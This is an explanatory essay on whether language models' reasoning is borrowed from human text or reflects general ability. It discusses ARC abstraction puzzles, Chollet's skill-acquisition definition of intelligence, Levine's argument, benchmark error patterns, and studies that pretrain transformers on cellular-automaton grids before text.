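# Do language models owe their abilities to human text or to general intelligence? Evidence from models that solve abstraction puzzles without words

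## Language models, general intelligence and ARC puzzles

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a neural network that learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and most of that text was written by people. The trained model can converse, write software, draft contracts and prove theorems. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about why this works so well. Some hold that the abilities come largely from people, who did the thinking and wrote down the results that the network learned. Others hold that training has produced a general ability to reason, and that text was only a convenient material to train on.

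Some of the evidence comes from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of wordless coloured-grid puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019 to test intelligence in people and machines. Very small neural networks now solve a fair share of these puzzles, although their training data contains no language. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), a report on a yearly contest to solve the puzzles, describes one such network with 7 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and another with 76,000. Kimi K3, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Reuters' *China’s Moonshot unveils world’s largest open AI model* (2026). That is 400,000 times as many as the first network and about 37 million times as many as the second.

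However, Vakde's blog post *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, which presents a rival puzzle network, points out that the count of 7 million leaves out more than 100 million other weights, which work rather like a lookup table. Including them reduces the factor from 400,000 to below 28,000, which is still an enormous gap.

If human text is the source of a machine's ability to reason, the success of wordless networks on ARC puzzles needs explaining. But nobody has built a wordless system that reasons about illnesses, machines and other people's motives as language models do, which is odd if text is dispensable.

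### How a language model learns

A neural network is a long calculation. It takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by its parameters (also called weights), adds up the products, applies a simple function to each sum, and repeats this over many layers to produce an output. Training means changing the weights a little at a time until the outputs are right.

Text has to be converted into numbers before it can enter such a calculation. Software first cuts it into tokens, which are whole words or parts of words. *Language and Thought* (Rothschild, 2024), a philosopher's essay on what language models reveal about the mind, puts the usual rate at one to three tokens per word. Each token in the vocabulary has its own list of numbers, called an embedding, and training adjusts the embeddings along with the other weights.

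The dominant design for the network is the transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017. Its distinctive operation is attention. At each position in the text, the network computes a score for every earlier position and mixes in information from those positions in proportion to the scores. To predict "are" rather than "is" after "the keys to the cabinet", the network needs a high score on "keys" and a low one on "cabinet", and training gradually adjusts the weights to produce such scores. After many such layers, the transformer assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of being next. In Rothschild's example, "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy", a good model puts most of the probability on "dog". To write, the model picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation.

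A transformer can train on puzzles alone because nothing in its design is specific to language. A token can stand for a piece of text or for the colour of one cell in a grid.

Training also needs a measure of error. The standard one is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next:

loss = −log p(next token | all earlier tokens)

With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 if the model gave "dog" a probability of one half, and 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. A procedure called gradient descent calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would have reduced the loss, and changes the weight slightly in that direction.

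Pretraining, the first and largest stage, repeats this over trillions of tokens of web pages, books and computer code. The resulting model continues text. Given a question, it may answer or it may produce more questions, because lists of questions also occur on the web. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers first train it further on chosen examples of good answers. They then train it by reward. The model attempts a problem many times, a person or a program grades the attempts, and the training makes the better ones more likely.

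heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on an international scientific assessment of AI, describes post-training as a growing source of improvement. This complicates the dispute over whether models owe their abilities to human text, because part of the skill of a model that has practised on a million graded mathematics problems comes from its own attempts, though it could hardly have begun on them without pretraining.

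An ordinary language model's weights stay fixed after training. Much of the work on ARC changes them while the model is in use. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes test-time training, in which the network trains briefly on the examples in a new puzzle before it answers, so each puzzle gets its own slightly different version of the network.

### Three meanings of "general intelligence"

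People who argue about whether language models have general intelligence often mean different things by the term, so they can disagree even when they agree completely about what the models do.

The plainest meaning of general intelligence is breadth of skill. A system is more generally intelligent the more tasks it does well, however it came to do them. Most benchmarks measure something like this. This definition is easy to apply but perhaps too easy to satisfy. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares rival definitions, warns that performance-based definitions can be so loose that existing systems pass trivially.

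Rothschild uses a more demanding notion, domain-general reasoning. Psychologists divide mental capacities into domains by subject matter, such as number, location, or the goals and desires of other agents. A system reasons domain-generally when it draws reasonably good inferences across a wide range of these domains, can combine information from several of them in a single inference, and goes beyond memorized answers in doing so. Rothschild gives the example of asking ChatGPT what happens to an unopened roll of toilet paper on a table with one leg an inch too short. To answer sensibly, ChatGPT has to combine the tilt of the table, the shape of the roll and the way round things move. Rothschild grants that the standard is a human one, since the domains that count are the ones in which people reason. It is also modest, because a system can meet it and still make mistakes that no person would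 make.

Chollet rejects performance as the measure altogether. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the 2019 paper that introduced ARC, Chollet defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the contest, reproduces the definition, which has four elements besides skill itself. The scope is the range of tasks under consideration. Priors are what the system has built in before it starts. Experience is what it goes through while learning. Generalization difficulty is how far the test situations lie from anything the system has met. Without its weighting terms, Chollet's formula averages this ratio over the tasks in the scope:

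generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Two systems with the same skill can therefore differ greatly in intelligence, if one of them needed more built-in knowledge or more practice to reach it. ARC Prize defends the definition by arguing that unlimited priors or training data let developers "buy" skill, which hides how well the system generalizes by itself. Chollet expresses the quantities in terms of algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces it. No procedure can compute that length in general, so the formula can guide the design of tests but can't be used to calculate a system's intelligence.

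A chess program can be highly skilled without general intelligence in any of these senses. It beats every human player but does nothing else, and it may have needed millions of practice games to reach that level. If it were bundled with a translation program, a weather model and a thousand other specialist programs, each addition would increase the bundle's breadth of skill but not its domain-general reasoning, because no program in the bundle could use what another computes.

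Someone can also be good at domain-general reasoning but slow to acquire new skills. A person who has read an entire library might draw on law, medicine and history to answer one question, yet need 5,000 hands of a new card game to play as well as a neighbour does after 20. This reader is an excellent reasoner by Rothschild's standard but a poor learner by Chollet's, because the reader needed 250 times as much experience to reach the same skill, assuming neither player knew anything useful about the game beforehand.

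In July 2026, OpenAI was puzzled that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, but did badly at ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small puzzle games. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives its verified score as 7.78%, where 100% means finishing every game as efficiently as people do on first exposure. The test setup was partly responsible. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that scores tripled when the model could retain its earlier reasoning and compact its growing record of the game. By September a successor had reached 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The episode illustrates the difference between knowing a great deal and learning quickly, but these gains make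 it poor evidence that language models must be slow learners.

Chollet's definition has its own weakness, more in the test than in the idea. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that a measure built around one class of abstraction puzzles may measure only aptitude for those puzzles. A network can be good at grid puzzles and unable to do anything else, just as a chess program can only play chess.

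### What text might supply

The two positions on language models are claims about what would have happened with different training data. According to the borrowing view, a network of the same design and size, trained with as much computation but no human language, would not have acquired domain-general reasoning, however rich its other training data was. According to the general-ability view, it would have, provided that the data was varied and structured enough, and text was used because it happened to be abundant, cheap and already on computers.

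Nobody has run that experiment at full scale. Rothschild thinks natural language is what makes general reasoning feasible for present systems, and observes that no AI system without extensive language training has shown anything comparable. That observation covers only the systems people have built so far, so it is consistent with the general-ability view.

"Text" is also too broad a term, because a model might get several things from its training data. The most obvious is knowledge, such as the facts that aspirin thins the blood, Lima is in Peru and glass breaks. Without such facts, a model could not say much about medicine or geography, however well it reasoned. In their January 2026 report on the 2025 contest, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues tie reasoning itself to knowledge. They argue that AI systems reason well in areas that their training data covers, whereas human reasoning does not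 depend on knowledge in the same way.

Text might also supply patterns of reasoning, because people write down how they got from one claim to another in proofs, court judgments, repair manuals and detective novels. Representing the method of elimination helps a network predict the next line of a detective's explanation, and that method also works on suspects who appear in no book. Whether this counts as borrowing is partly a matter of taste. A student who learns to reason from a teacher's proofs has also borrowed the method, but can use it on problems the teacher never saw.

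Finally, models can reason in language. Current models often write out intermediate steps before they answer, and those steps become part of the input for what follows. Chollet and colleagues suggest that such a chain of thought works like a program in natural language, in which each step changes the model's internal state. A model could have all the facts and patterns of inference and still fail at long problems because it had nowhere to store intermediate results.

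Someone can consistently believe that language models borrow their knowledge from human text but not their reasoning. Networks that solve ARC puzzles without language help test the claim about reasoning. The puzzles require no facts about the world, so knowledge from text should matter little, and a network without language cannot reason in sentences. If it solves a puzzle, it must have got its patterns of inference from training on other puzzles, from choices its designers built into it, or from the examples in the puzzle itself, rather than from human prose.

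### How an ARC puzzle works

An ARC puzzle, or task, shows at least two demonstration pairs, and typically three. Each pair consists of an input grid and the output grid that a hidden rule produces from it. The solver is given a new input grid, the test input, and has to construct its output. Grids are rectangles of at most 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours. The solver gets two attempts per test input, and an attempt is correct only if the whole grid is right, including its height and width.

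Here is a small invented example, with 0 for black, 1 for blue, 2 for red and 3 for green.

```
              Input       Output

Pair 1        2 0 0       0 0 2
              0 0 0       0 0 0
              0 0 0       0 0 0

Pair 2        1 0 3       3 0 1
              1 0 0       0 0 1
              0 2 0       0 2 0

Test          0 2 1       ? ? ?
              3 0 0       ? ? ?
              0 0 1       ? ? ?
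```

Several rules fit the first pair. The red cell may have moved two columns to the right, or the whole grid may have made a quarter-turn clockwise or flipped left to right. Of these, only the flip fits the second pair. A shift of two columns would have pushed the green and red cells off the grid, but both are still there. A quarter-turn would have put the two blue cells side by side in the top row, but they are still one above the other. The flip accounts for all nine cells, since it reverses every row and leaves the red cell in the middle column where it was. Reversing each row of the test input gives the answer.

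```
1 2 0
0 0 3
1 0 0
```

An answer with eight of the nine cells correct would score zero. A random guess would almost certainly fail even at this size, because a 3-by-3 grid in ten colours has a billion possible fillings, and a 30-by-30 grid has 10 to the power of 900. Most real puzzles are harder than this one because their grids are larger and the rule may combine several steps, such as finding the largest shape, counting its holes and recolouring it according to the count.

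People write every task by hand and give each a different rule, so that nobody can prepare for a particular puzzle in advance. *PotARCin* (2026), a study of what ARC scores measure, applies Chollet's definition to these tasks by treating the demonstration pairs as the experience and the rule that the solver infers from them as the skill. The tasks deliberately provide very little experience, only two or three examples each.

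Priors are the other half of the ratio, and Chollet tried to hold them constant. The puzzles require no language or specialized facts, but they do assume what psychologists call core knowledge: that the world contains objects which hold together and persist, that things come in small countable numbers, and that shapes have simple geometric and topological properties, such as symmetry, inside and outside, and touching and not touching. These concepts are innate or nearly so. Children typically have them before the age of four, and people everywhere share them. A machine has to get them from its designers or from training, and the public training puzzles are meant to show all of them. A network trained without words therefore still learns from human work, since people made the puzzles and chose the concepts, but that work is far narrower in scope than the text language models learn from.

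The original collection, now called ARC-AGI-1, has 1,000 tasks. The public part consists of 400 fairly easy training tasks and 400 harder evaluation tasks, which researchers can use to check their own progress. Another 100 hard tasks are semi-private. ARC Prize has never published them, but it sends them to commercial models over the internet, so they could leak to the companies. The last 100 are fully private, and contest entrants run their programs on them offline. Vakde argues that only private scores should count for language models, because they may have trained on the answers to the public tasks, which are online.

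The claim that people find the puzzles easy rests on several small studies. Two people scored 97% and 98% on the original private tasks, and between them solved every task. In another study, ten Amazon Mechanical Turk workers attempted each public evaluation task, and for 99% of the tasks, at least one of the ten succeeded. This second result does not show that an average person would solve nearly all of the tasks, because a task counted as solved even if only one of the ten solved it.

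A more serious problem is that machines can solve many of the puzzles by brute force. The successful programs in the first contest, in 2020, did almost no learning. They tried huge numbers of combinations of ready-made grid operations until one fitted the demonstration pairs. The best entry solved about 20% of the private tasks, but Chollet and colleagues note in their report on the 2024 contest that all the 2020 entries pooled together would have solved 49%. Blind search with operations that people designed is close to the opposite of what Chollet meant by intelligence, so a middling score on ARC-AGI-1 means little unless we know how the solver got it.

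A score also leaves out most of the denominator in Chollet's ratio. It measures how many rules a system found from two or three examples, but doesn't account for the million similar puzzles the system may have trained on beforehand or the electricity it used. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the benchmark, found systems with similar accuracy whose efficiency differed by a factor of more than a thousand. *PotARCin* also questions whether a solver that produces the right grid has acquired the rule as a skill it can reuse in closely related cases.

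Two later versions were created in response to machines' success on the first. ARC-AGI-2 keeps the grids, demonstration pairs and core knowledge but has more complex rules. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced it, reports that it also has fewer tasks that near-trivial methods can solve. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small interactive games on a 64-by-64 grid in 16 colours. The player is told which actions are legal but has to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error.

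The games' scoring comes closer to Chollet's definition because it counts actions. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper on the third version, compares the number of actions a system needs to finish a level with a human baseline and squares the resulting efficiency. A system that takes 40 actions where the baseline is 20 has an efficiency of one half and gets a quarter of the credit for that level. Actions used to explore also count, so finding the rules by trying every action lowers a system's score.

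Text-trained systems now do well on both later versions of the puzzles, ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports that one contest entry built on an open language model scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 on the one for ARC-AGI-3. According to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), the best private score on ARC-AGI-2 in the 2026 contest was 91.25%, up from 24.03% a year earlier.

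## What a model learns from predicting human text

The language models that now do well on ARC were first trained to predict text. During this pretraining, gradient descent reduces only the loss on the next token. Nobody adds facts, grammar or logic to the network separately, so whatever a pretrained model can do must have come from learning to predict what people wrote.

### From prediction error to knowledge

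An untrained network has random weights, so it gives every token about the same probability. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, its loss is about 11.5. The first improvements come easily, because some tokens, such as "the" and the comma, are far more common than others, and "United" often comes before "States" or "Kingdom". Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* that language models learn shallow, local patterns like these before more complex ones.

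After that, the network can reduce its loss much further only by representing some of what the text is about. Grammar allows any sea after "The Danube flows into the", so the network needs geographical information to predict "Black". Nobody marks the sentence as a fact to learn, but training adjusts the weights to make "Black" more probable there because that reduces the error whenever a writer mentions where the Danube ends.

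A network learns human categories in the same way. A plant is a weed because it grows where someone doesn't want it, not because of any feature of the plant itself. Predicting that people pull weeds out of flower beds but seldom out of forests requires a network to represent something about what gardeners are trying to do. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025) calls such concepts "culturally evolved abstractions", which a learner picks up along with the language. It also points out that nobody needs language to learn that water is wet. Text has separate words for dandelions and roses, and millions of sentences that treat them differently. A network trained on photographs of gardens would have to learn without these cues that dandelions and roses belong in different groups.

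Text also varies with its author. The same complaint is worded differently in a solicitor's letter than in a message to a friend, and a network predicts both better if its internal state reflects which kind of text it is processing. The most likely continuation of a careless pupil's homework contains careless mistakes. A network that predicts text well can therefore imitate bad reasoners as well as good ones, and post-training has to make it imitate the good ones by default.

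Reasoning is the important case in the dispute over whether language models borrow their abilities from human text. Here is a worked solution of the kind common on school websites, with the last number missing.

```
A crate holds 24 bottles. How many bottles are in 17 crates?

17 × 24 = 17 × 20 + 17 × 4
        = 340 + 68
        = ?
```

Suppose every number up to 999 is a single token. The table shows the loss on the missing number if the network has narrowed it down to a set of candidates and assigns each one the same probability.

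| What the network has worked out | Candidates left | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| The answer has three digits | 900 | 6.8 |
| It also ends in 8, because 0 + 8 = 8 | 90 | 4.5 |
| It is close to 410, between 405 and 414 | 10 | 2.3 |
| It is close to 410 and ends in 8 | 1 | 0 |

Grammar and subject matter help the network only with the first row. Knowing about bottles and crates doesn't make 408 more likely than 407, so the network has to add 340 and 68 to choose between them. When training reduces the error here, it strengthens weights that do part of the addition, including those that direct attention from the blank to the two numbers on the line above. The average loss on such lines never quite reaches zero because some published sums are wrong.

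A network could memorize sums instead of learning to add, but this would soon stop working, because there are 81 million ways to add one four-digit number to another and most appear rarely or never in the training data. A procedure for adding takes up far less of the network than a table that size, and it also works for sums that nobody has written down.

Still, the table shows that the network need not use the textbook procedure. A network that combines a rough estimate with the last digit gets 408 without carrying a one, so we can't tell from the right answer how the network found it. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) similarly argues that superficial regularities and abstractions based on meaning can both generate plausible text, so the mechanism is hard to infer from the response alone. The paper's evidence, from tasks that resemble invented languages, favours abstraction.

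The intermediate lines of the solution also matter, because they split the work into steps that are each easy to predict. If the solution had been only "17 × 24 = 408", the network would have had to do two multiplications and an addition in a single pass through its layers. A model that learns to predict these lines, which people wrote for other people, is also learning to write its own chains of thought.

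Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that critics who call a language model only a next-token predictor, as some do, confuse levels of explanation, because at the level where the description fits a language model, people are also predictors, of what their senses will deliver next. The arithmetic example partly supports this argument. The training objective determines which errors shrink but leaves open which computations the model uses to shrink them, and adding two numbers is one such computation. A more interesting objection starts from the fact that people decided bottles, crates and written-out sums were worth putting on a page.

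### Levine's argument that models copy minds

Sergey Levine, a robotics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-founder of the company Physical Intelligence, published the essay *Language Models in Plato's Cave* in June 2025. The title refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things.

Levine starts from an idea that many people find attractive, that the human mind may acquire its abilities through something similar to next-token prediction. The idea rests on an analogy with Hooke's law, the simple equation for how a spring behaves, which scientists accept because it is both simple and good at prediction. Next-token prediction is also simple, and it produces abilities that resemble those of the human mind.

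Levine offers a different explanation. People learned about the world by living in it, then wrote down some of what they thought. A language model may get its abilities from that writing rather than from observing the world. Levine calls this an "incredibly indirect process for scanning human brains", and the result is a crude copy of how people think. The model acquires some of their mental representations without needing the learning process that produced them.

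The main evidence that prediction alone is not enough is the comparison with video. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, Levine said that video models generated impressive clips but had not become systems with a deep understanding of the world that people could ask to do other things, even though the idea of reaching intelligence by predicting video is older than the idea of reaching it by predicting text. If prediction were enough, a network that predicts video should do at least as well as one that predicts text, because video contains so much more of the physical world.

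Levine gives the example of a camera pointed out of a window at clouds, water, cars and pedestrians. A network could reduce its prediction error by learning how people behave in crowds or how ice particles move in clouds, and there would always be more such detail to learn. Most of the error in a video comes from details that don't matter to anyone, such as the exact shape of each ripple, and the network uses its weights to model them. Text, by contrast, has "already been abstracted into those bits that we as humans care about". Nearly every token is there because a person thought it worth writing.

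This is a narrower claim than "models only repeat what people said". Levine told Patel about asking a language model for a recipe written in the International Phonetic Alphabet, which dictionaries use to show how single words sound. The model produced one by combining what it had learned about recipes and phonetic spelling, although it had almost certainly never seen a recipe in that form.

According to Levine, the copy lacks the way people acquire such abilities. A network could therefore copy enough human thinking to reason across many domains, as Rothschild's notion of general intelligence requires, and still be a poor learner by Chollet's standard. Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, reaches a similar conclusion from research on language and planning. Models often perform impressively on linguistic tasks but tend to process language differently from people, and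 for the most part they learn and generalize less efficiently in reasoning tasks.

Programmable Mutter's *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?* takes a related position that goes further than Levine's. It restates an argument that its author made with Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans, that people should regard language models as cultural and social technologies, not as intelligent agents on the way to general intelligence. Levine's argument doesn't require this, because a copy of human reasoning that works on new problems might still be an intelligent agent.

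There are at least three objections to Levine's argument. One is that video models have lacked computing power. A minute of video contains far more data than a page of text, and if most of that data describes ripples, a network must be much larger before it has capacity left to model the pedestrians. In that case text was a shortcut to general ability, not its source, and video models will catch up. Levine's account is compatible with this objection, because it explains why learning from video takes so much computation but doesn't show that it is impossible.

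Another objection also draws on Plato's cave. Quanta Magazine describes the "Platonic representation hypothesis" of a team at MIT, which holds that very different AI models are converging on a shared internal representation of the world. Here the real world is outside the cave, and text and pictures are both its shadows. If a network trained on pictures arranges its concepts much as a language model does, human writing can't be the only source of that arrangement. This is a good reason to doubt that language models have copied only minds. It less clearly answers the point about video, because two networks can represent cats and dogs similarly while only one of them can draft a contract. Pictures also reflect human interests, since people choose what to photograph.

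The last difficulty is that AI systems now produce results that no person had reached. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions two in mathematics: a formally verified result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. No text contained those proofs, but a model could have copied the methods and then improved on them through the graded practice of post-training. Levine's argument is best read as a claim about pretraining, and it sets no obvious limit on what a system can later do with a copied method.

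### Where the text shows

If models get their abilities from what people wrote, they should do worse when a familiar text suggests the wrong answer, and when a task depends on something people do but don't explain in writing.

An older example of the first kind comes from school arithmetic. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes research at Apple that added irrelevant details to simple word problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. All the models tested did substantially worse on such variations than on the original problems. Most school problems require every number they give, so a network that has learned this pattern will tend to use the 5.

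Those models are now out of date, and *Humanity's First Exam* has more current results. Kelly and colleagues at Google wrote 136 questions that people find easy and added three close variants of each, making 544 in total. They kept a question only if at least one model in a test panel got it wrong, and they kept an original question only if at least three out of four people solved it. They then asked 18 newer models every question six times.

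The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% under a stricter standard requiring four correct answers in a row to a question and to each of its three variants. So the models nearly always do these tasks correctly, but not every time. The team had selected these questions because models had failed them.

In 8% of the wrong answers, the model had responded to the familiar version of a question or accepted a false premise. One example would be answering the riddle about ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river with the usual sequence of crossings, even when the boat has room for all three and a single trip is enough. The usual answer appears in many books and websites, so pretraining gives it a high probability once the wolf and the goat are mentioned. We would expect such mistakes from a system that learned from text,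 but people make them too. When Kelly and colleagues asked four people about an event that never happened, three named a real treaty.

Far more of the wrong answers, 73%, were errors of visual perception. Misjudging a position, direction or path accounted for 31% of the total, and miscounting objects for 23%. But 58% of the questions included a picture. The figures also depend on how an AI model classified the errors, although a second model assigned the same cause in 84% of cases.

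Kelly and colleagues ran the models at low and high effort (shorter and longer chains of thought). When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high effort, its score under the strict standard rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual tasks. Across all 18 models, extra effort added an average of 29.7 percentage points on logical deduction and 1.9 on counting objects. This makes sense if a model can reason only about what it has already extracted from the picture. In that case, a model that had registered only five of the six keys on a ring would not find the sixth by reasoning longer.

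People showed the opposite profile. They had the most difficulty with logical deduction, where models had almost none. On the full set of candidate questions, human accuracy was lowest in mathematical and symbolic tasks, at 76%, and highest in vision, at 84%. On the original questions that made it into the final exam, models scored 98% in mathematical and symbolic tasks and 83% in vision. Because the two sets of questions differ, only the order of the categories is comparable.

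Two other tests found similar weaknesses. *HumanSightBench* (2026) collected 2,876 short visual questions that people find easy and found consistent weaknesses in the models it tested. *StateSight* (2026) tests whether models can reconstruct a spatial arrangement from an image. The most common errors were misperceiving or misreconstructing the image, followed by choosing the wrong line of reasoning.

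This evidence fits Levine's account well, since people have written down a great many deductions but hardly anyone has described how to see that no steam is rising from a mug. It fits equally well with the explanation that the models' visual components are weak. Levine described a model that handles pictures as a language model with a small "pseudo visual cortex" attached. If that component works poorly, the model will misread pictures whether its reasoning came from human text or from somewhere else. The gap between visual and mathematical scores is also narrowing. Under the strict standard, Claude Fable 5.1, an older model from Anthropic, scored 30.5% on the visual questions and 70.8% on the mathematical ones, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90.2% and 98.3%.

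Error patterns are therefore decent evidence that text has shaped which problems are easy for models. They can't show that a model needs text to reason, because testing that requires changing the training data.

### Training on grids before text

Lee and colleagues did so, though only for the first part of training. They hypothesize that text is useful for training because of its structure, not its meaning. Predicting a well-structured sequence forces a network to learn the process that generated it, and this might be just as useful when the sequence has nothing to do with people.

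Lee and colleagues generated their sequences with neural cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that changes in steps. At each step, the same rule sets every cell's new value based on its current value and those of its neighbours. In a neural cellular automaton, the rule is a small neural network. They used these networks only as a convenient way to get new arbitrary rules, so they gave each one random weights and did not train it.

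The procedure for one training sequence was as follows:

1. Draw a random rule and a random 12-by-12 grid in which each cell has one of ten values.
2. Apply the rule repeatedly and record the grid after each step.
3. Compress the record with the ordinary file-compression program gzip. Discard it if it shrinks to half its size or less, since that means the pattern is too regular.
4. Cut each grid into 2-by-2 blocks and turn each block into a token. With ten values and four cells there are 10,000 possible blocks.
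5. String the tokens together, grid after grid, up to a limit of 2,048.

A transformer then learned to predict the next token in these sequences, as it would with text. Every sequence had a different rule, so memorizing could help only a little. To predict the later grids, the model had to infer the rule from the earlier ones. Solving an ARC puzzle requires a similar inference, and the ten values match ARC's ten colours, but nobody chose the rules here to suit human concepts.

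After 164 million tokens of this, Lee and colleagues threw away the embeddings for the grid tokens, kept the rest of the network and trained it on text in the normal way. They call the first stage "pre-pre-training". For comparison, they trained some networks on text without a first stage, and others with a first stage of nested brackets or ordinary web text.

They measured the results in perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the average loss, or roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. In networks of up to 3 billion parameters, starting with grids lowered perplexity by about 4% to 6% in most comparisons, and the networks reached the ordinary network's final level up to 1.6 times as fast. A 6% drop in perplexity is a modest improvement, equal to a drop of about 0.06 in the loss.

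Surprisingly, grids worked better than text as a first stage of training. Lee and colleagues started one network on 1.6 billion tokens of good web text, about ten times the amount of grid data, and let it keep its embeddings. The network that started on grids still ended up with 5% lower perplexity. Every network in the comparison then trained on about 9 billion tokens of text, and grids made up less than 2% of what the grid-trained network saw, so the result does not show that grids are better training data than language overall.

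The benefits for reasoning were mixed. On a set of school mathematics problems, the share that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%. On a broader collection of reasoning tasks, the share solved at least once in four attempts rose from 25.9% to 36.5%. A small advantage in programming was not statistically significant.

Lee and colleagues also reset different parts of the network between the two stages to find out what it had carried over from grids to text. Resetting the attention layers hurt performance most. The other layers seemed to hold patterns specific to grids, which interfered with performance on one collection of web text. Grid training also produced many attention units that find an earlier occurrence of the current token, so that the network can copy what came after it. Researchers consider these units important for learning from examples in the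 input. Networks trained on grids had 22 times as many of them as untrained networks did. This is probably the most interesting finding for the question of whether models borrow their abilities from us, since it shows that a general-purpose reasoning mechanism can develop without human text.

### The better baseline

The gain in language modelling has replicated less well. *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) repeated one of the experiments with a 400-million-parameter network, the same amount of grid data and about 9 billion tokens of text. Perplexity improved by 5.4%, compared with the 8.6% that Lee and colleagues had reported for their best network of that size on the same collection of text.

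Stern and colleagues then changed the spread of the random numbers that fill the embeddings before training. The original setup used a standard deviation of 1, and they used 0.02. With these smaller starting values, the network trained only on text improved by 9.0%, more than the grids had ever added. The network that started with grids improved less, and the two became indistinguishable. Choosing better starting values therefore gave much of the apparent benefit of learning from grids.

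Lee and colleagues had anticipated an objection like this and found that grid training beat a different method of choosing starting weights, but they hadn't tried this one. Their text control may have had another handicap. Stern and colleagues found that splitting text training into two stages, and resetting the training algorithm's internal records in between, makes the final result worse. Earlier studies in this field had run their controls that way.

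When text was scarce, training first on grids or nested brackets still helped. Stern and colleagues gave a 336-million-parameter network only 50 million or 100 million tokens of text, which researchers compare with the amount of language a person might learn from, and found a benefit even over the best starting weights they tried. The advantage was gone by 1 billion tokens, and commercial language models train on trillions.

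These networks had received the grid training on top of a fixed amount of text. Stern and colleagues tested whether that computing power would be better spent on more text. When they held the total fixed and gave the synthetic data between 1% and 10% of it, prediction of text never improved, and it often got worse. This was true even when the network had only 100 million tokens of text, because rereading the same text was more useful than seeing new grids. It was also true of an 881-million-parameter network with a budget of 50 billion tokens.

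Forgetting may be part of the reason. The networks got worse at predicting the synthetic sequences as soon as text training began, and kept getting worse. The same thing happened when the first stage used computer code, which shares most of its vocabulary with ordinary text, so the change in vocabulary can't be the whole explanation. Mixing a little synthetic data into every batch prevented the forgetting but didn't significantly improve text prediction.

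Stern and colleagues make a strong case, but they tested only networks with fewer than a billion parameters, while the largest in the original study had 3 billion. Nobody has yet checked whether that network's 6% gain also disappears with better starting weights, though the smaller network's behavior gives reason to doubt that it would survive. Stern and colleagues blame the separate first stage more than the synthetic data, and they leave open whether a better way of mixing in the synthetic data would help.

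Both studies share a limitation that is more serious for the dispute about human text. They measure success mainly by how well a network predicts text, and the best preparation for that is, unsurprisingly, more text. A network could reason very well about grids, or about anything else without words, and gain little on that measure. The studies show that a network can learn to infer hidden rules from wordless data, and that this skill adds little to a language model that already has plenty of text to train on. They don't show whether a system could get from there to general reasoning with little or no language. Lee and colleagues hope eventually to do all of pretraining on synthetic data, then add a small, carefully chosen body of text to supply meaning. That would be a much better test of the borrowing view, but no one has run it.

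## The argument that language makes general reasoning possible

Until somebody trains a large network with almost no human language, we can only compare existing AI systems. Rothschild does this in *Language and Thought* (2024, lightly edited in May 2026). Companies and universities have trained neural networks on text, photographs, video, board games and driving, and Rothschild treats this work as one very expensive experiment in cognitive science. On this reading, the main result is that adding language to a network transforms what it can do.

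The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems with extensive training in natural language reason well across many domains.
2. AI systems without such training do not.
3. The best explanation is that language is abstract and compressed enough to make general reasoning tractable, that is, feasible with realistic amounts of data and computing power.
4. Language is therefore what makes general reasoning possible in today's AI systems.

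Premises 1 and 2 describe a correlation, and language models differ from other systems in more than their training data. For example, companies have put far more money and computing power into them. So the argument needs premise 3, which is meant to explain what language contributes.

### A stolen bicycle in words and on video

Rothschild compares two ways of telling someone about a theft. The message "your bicycle has been stolen" has 24 letters, which computers commonly store at 8 bits each. A 15-second video of the theft, at the quality of a basic video call, takes about 100 kilobytes per second.

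```
Message    24 letters × 8 bits                        =        192 bits
Video      15 seconds × 100,000 bytes × 8 bits        = 12,000,000 bits
```

With spaces counted, the message is 224 bits, and the video is still more than 50,000 times as large. Thirty seconds of the video would need about as much storage as all of *War and Peace*.

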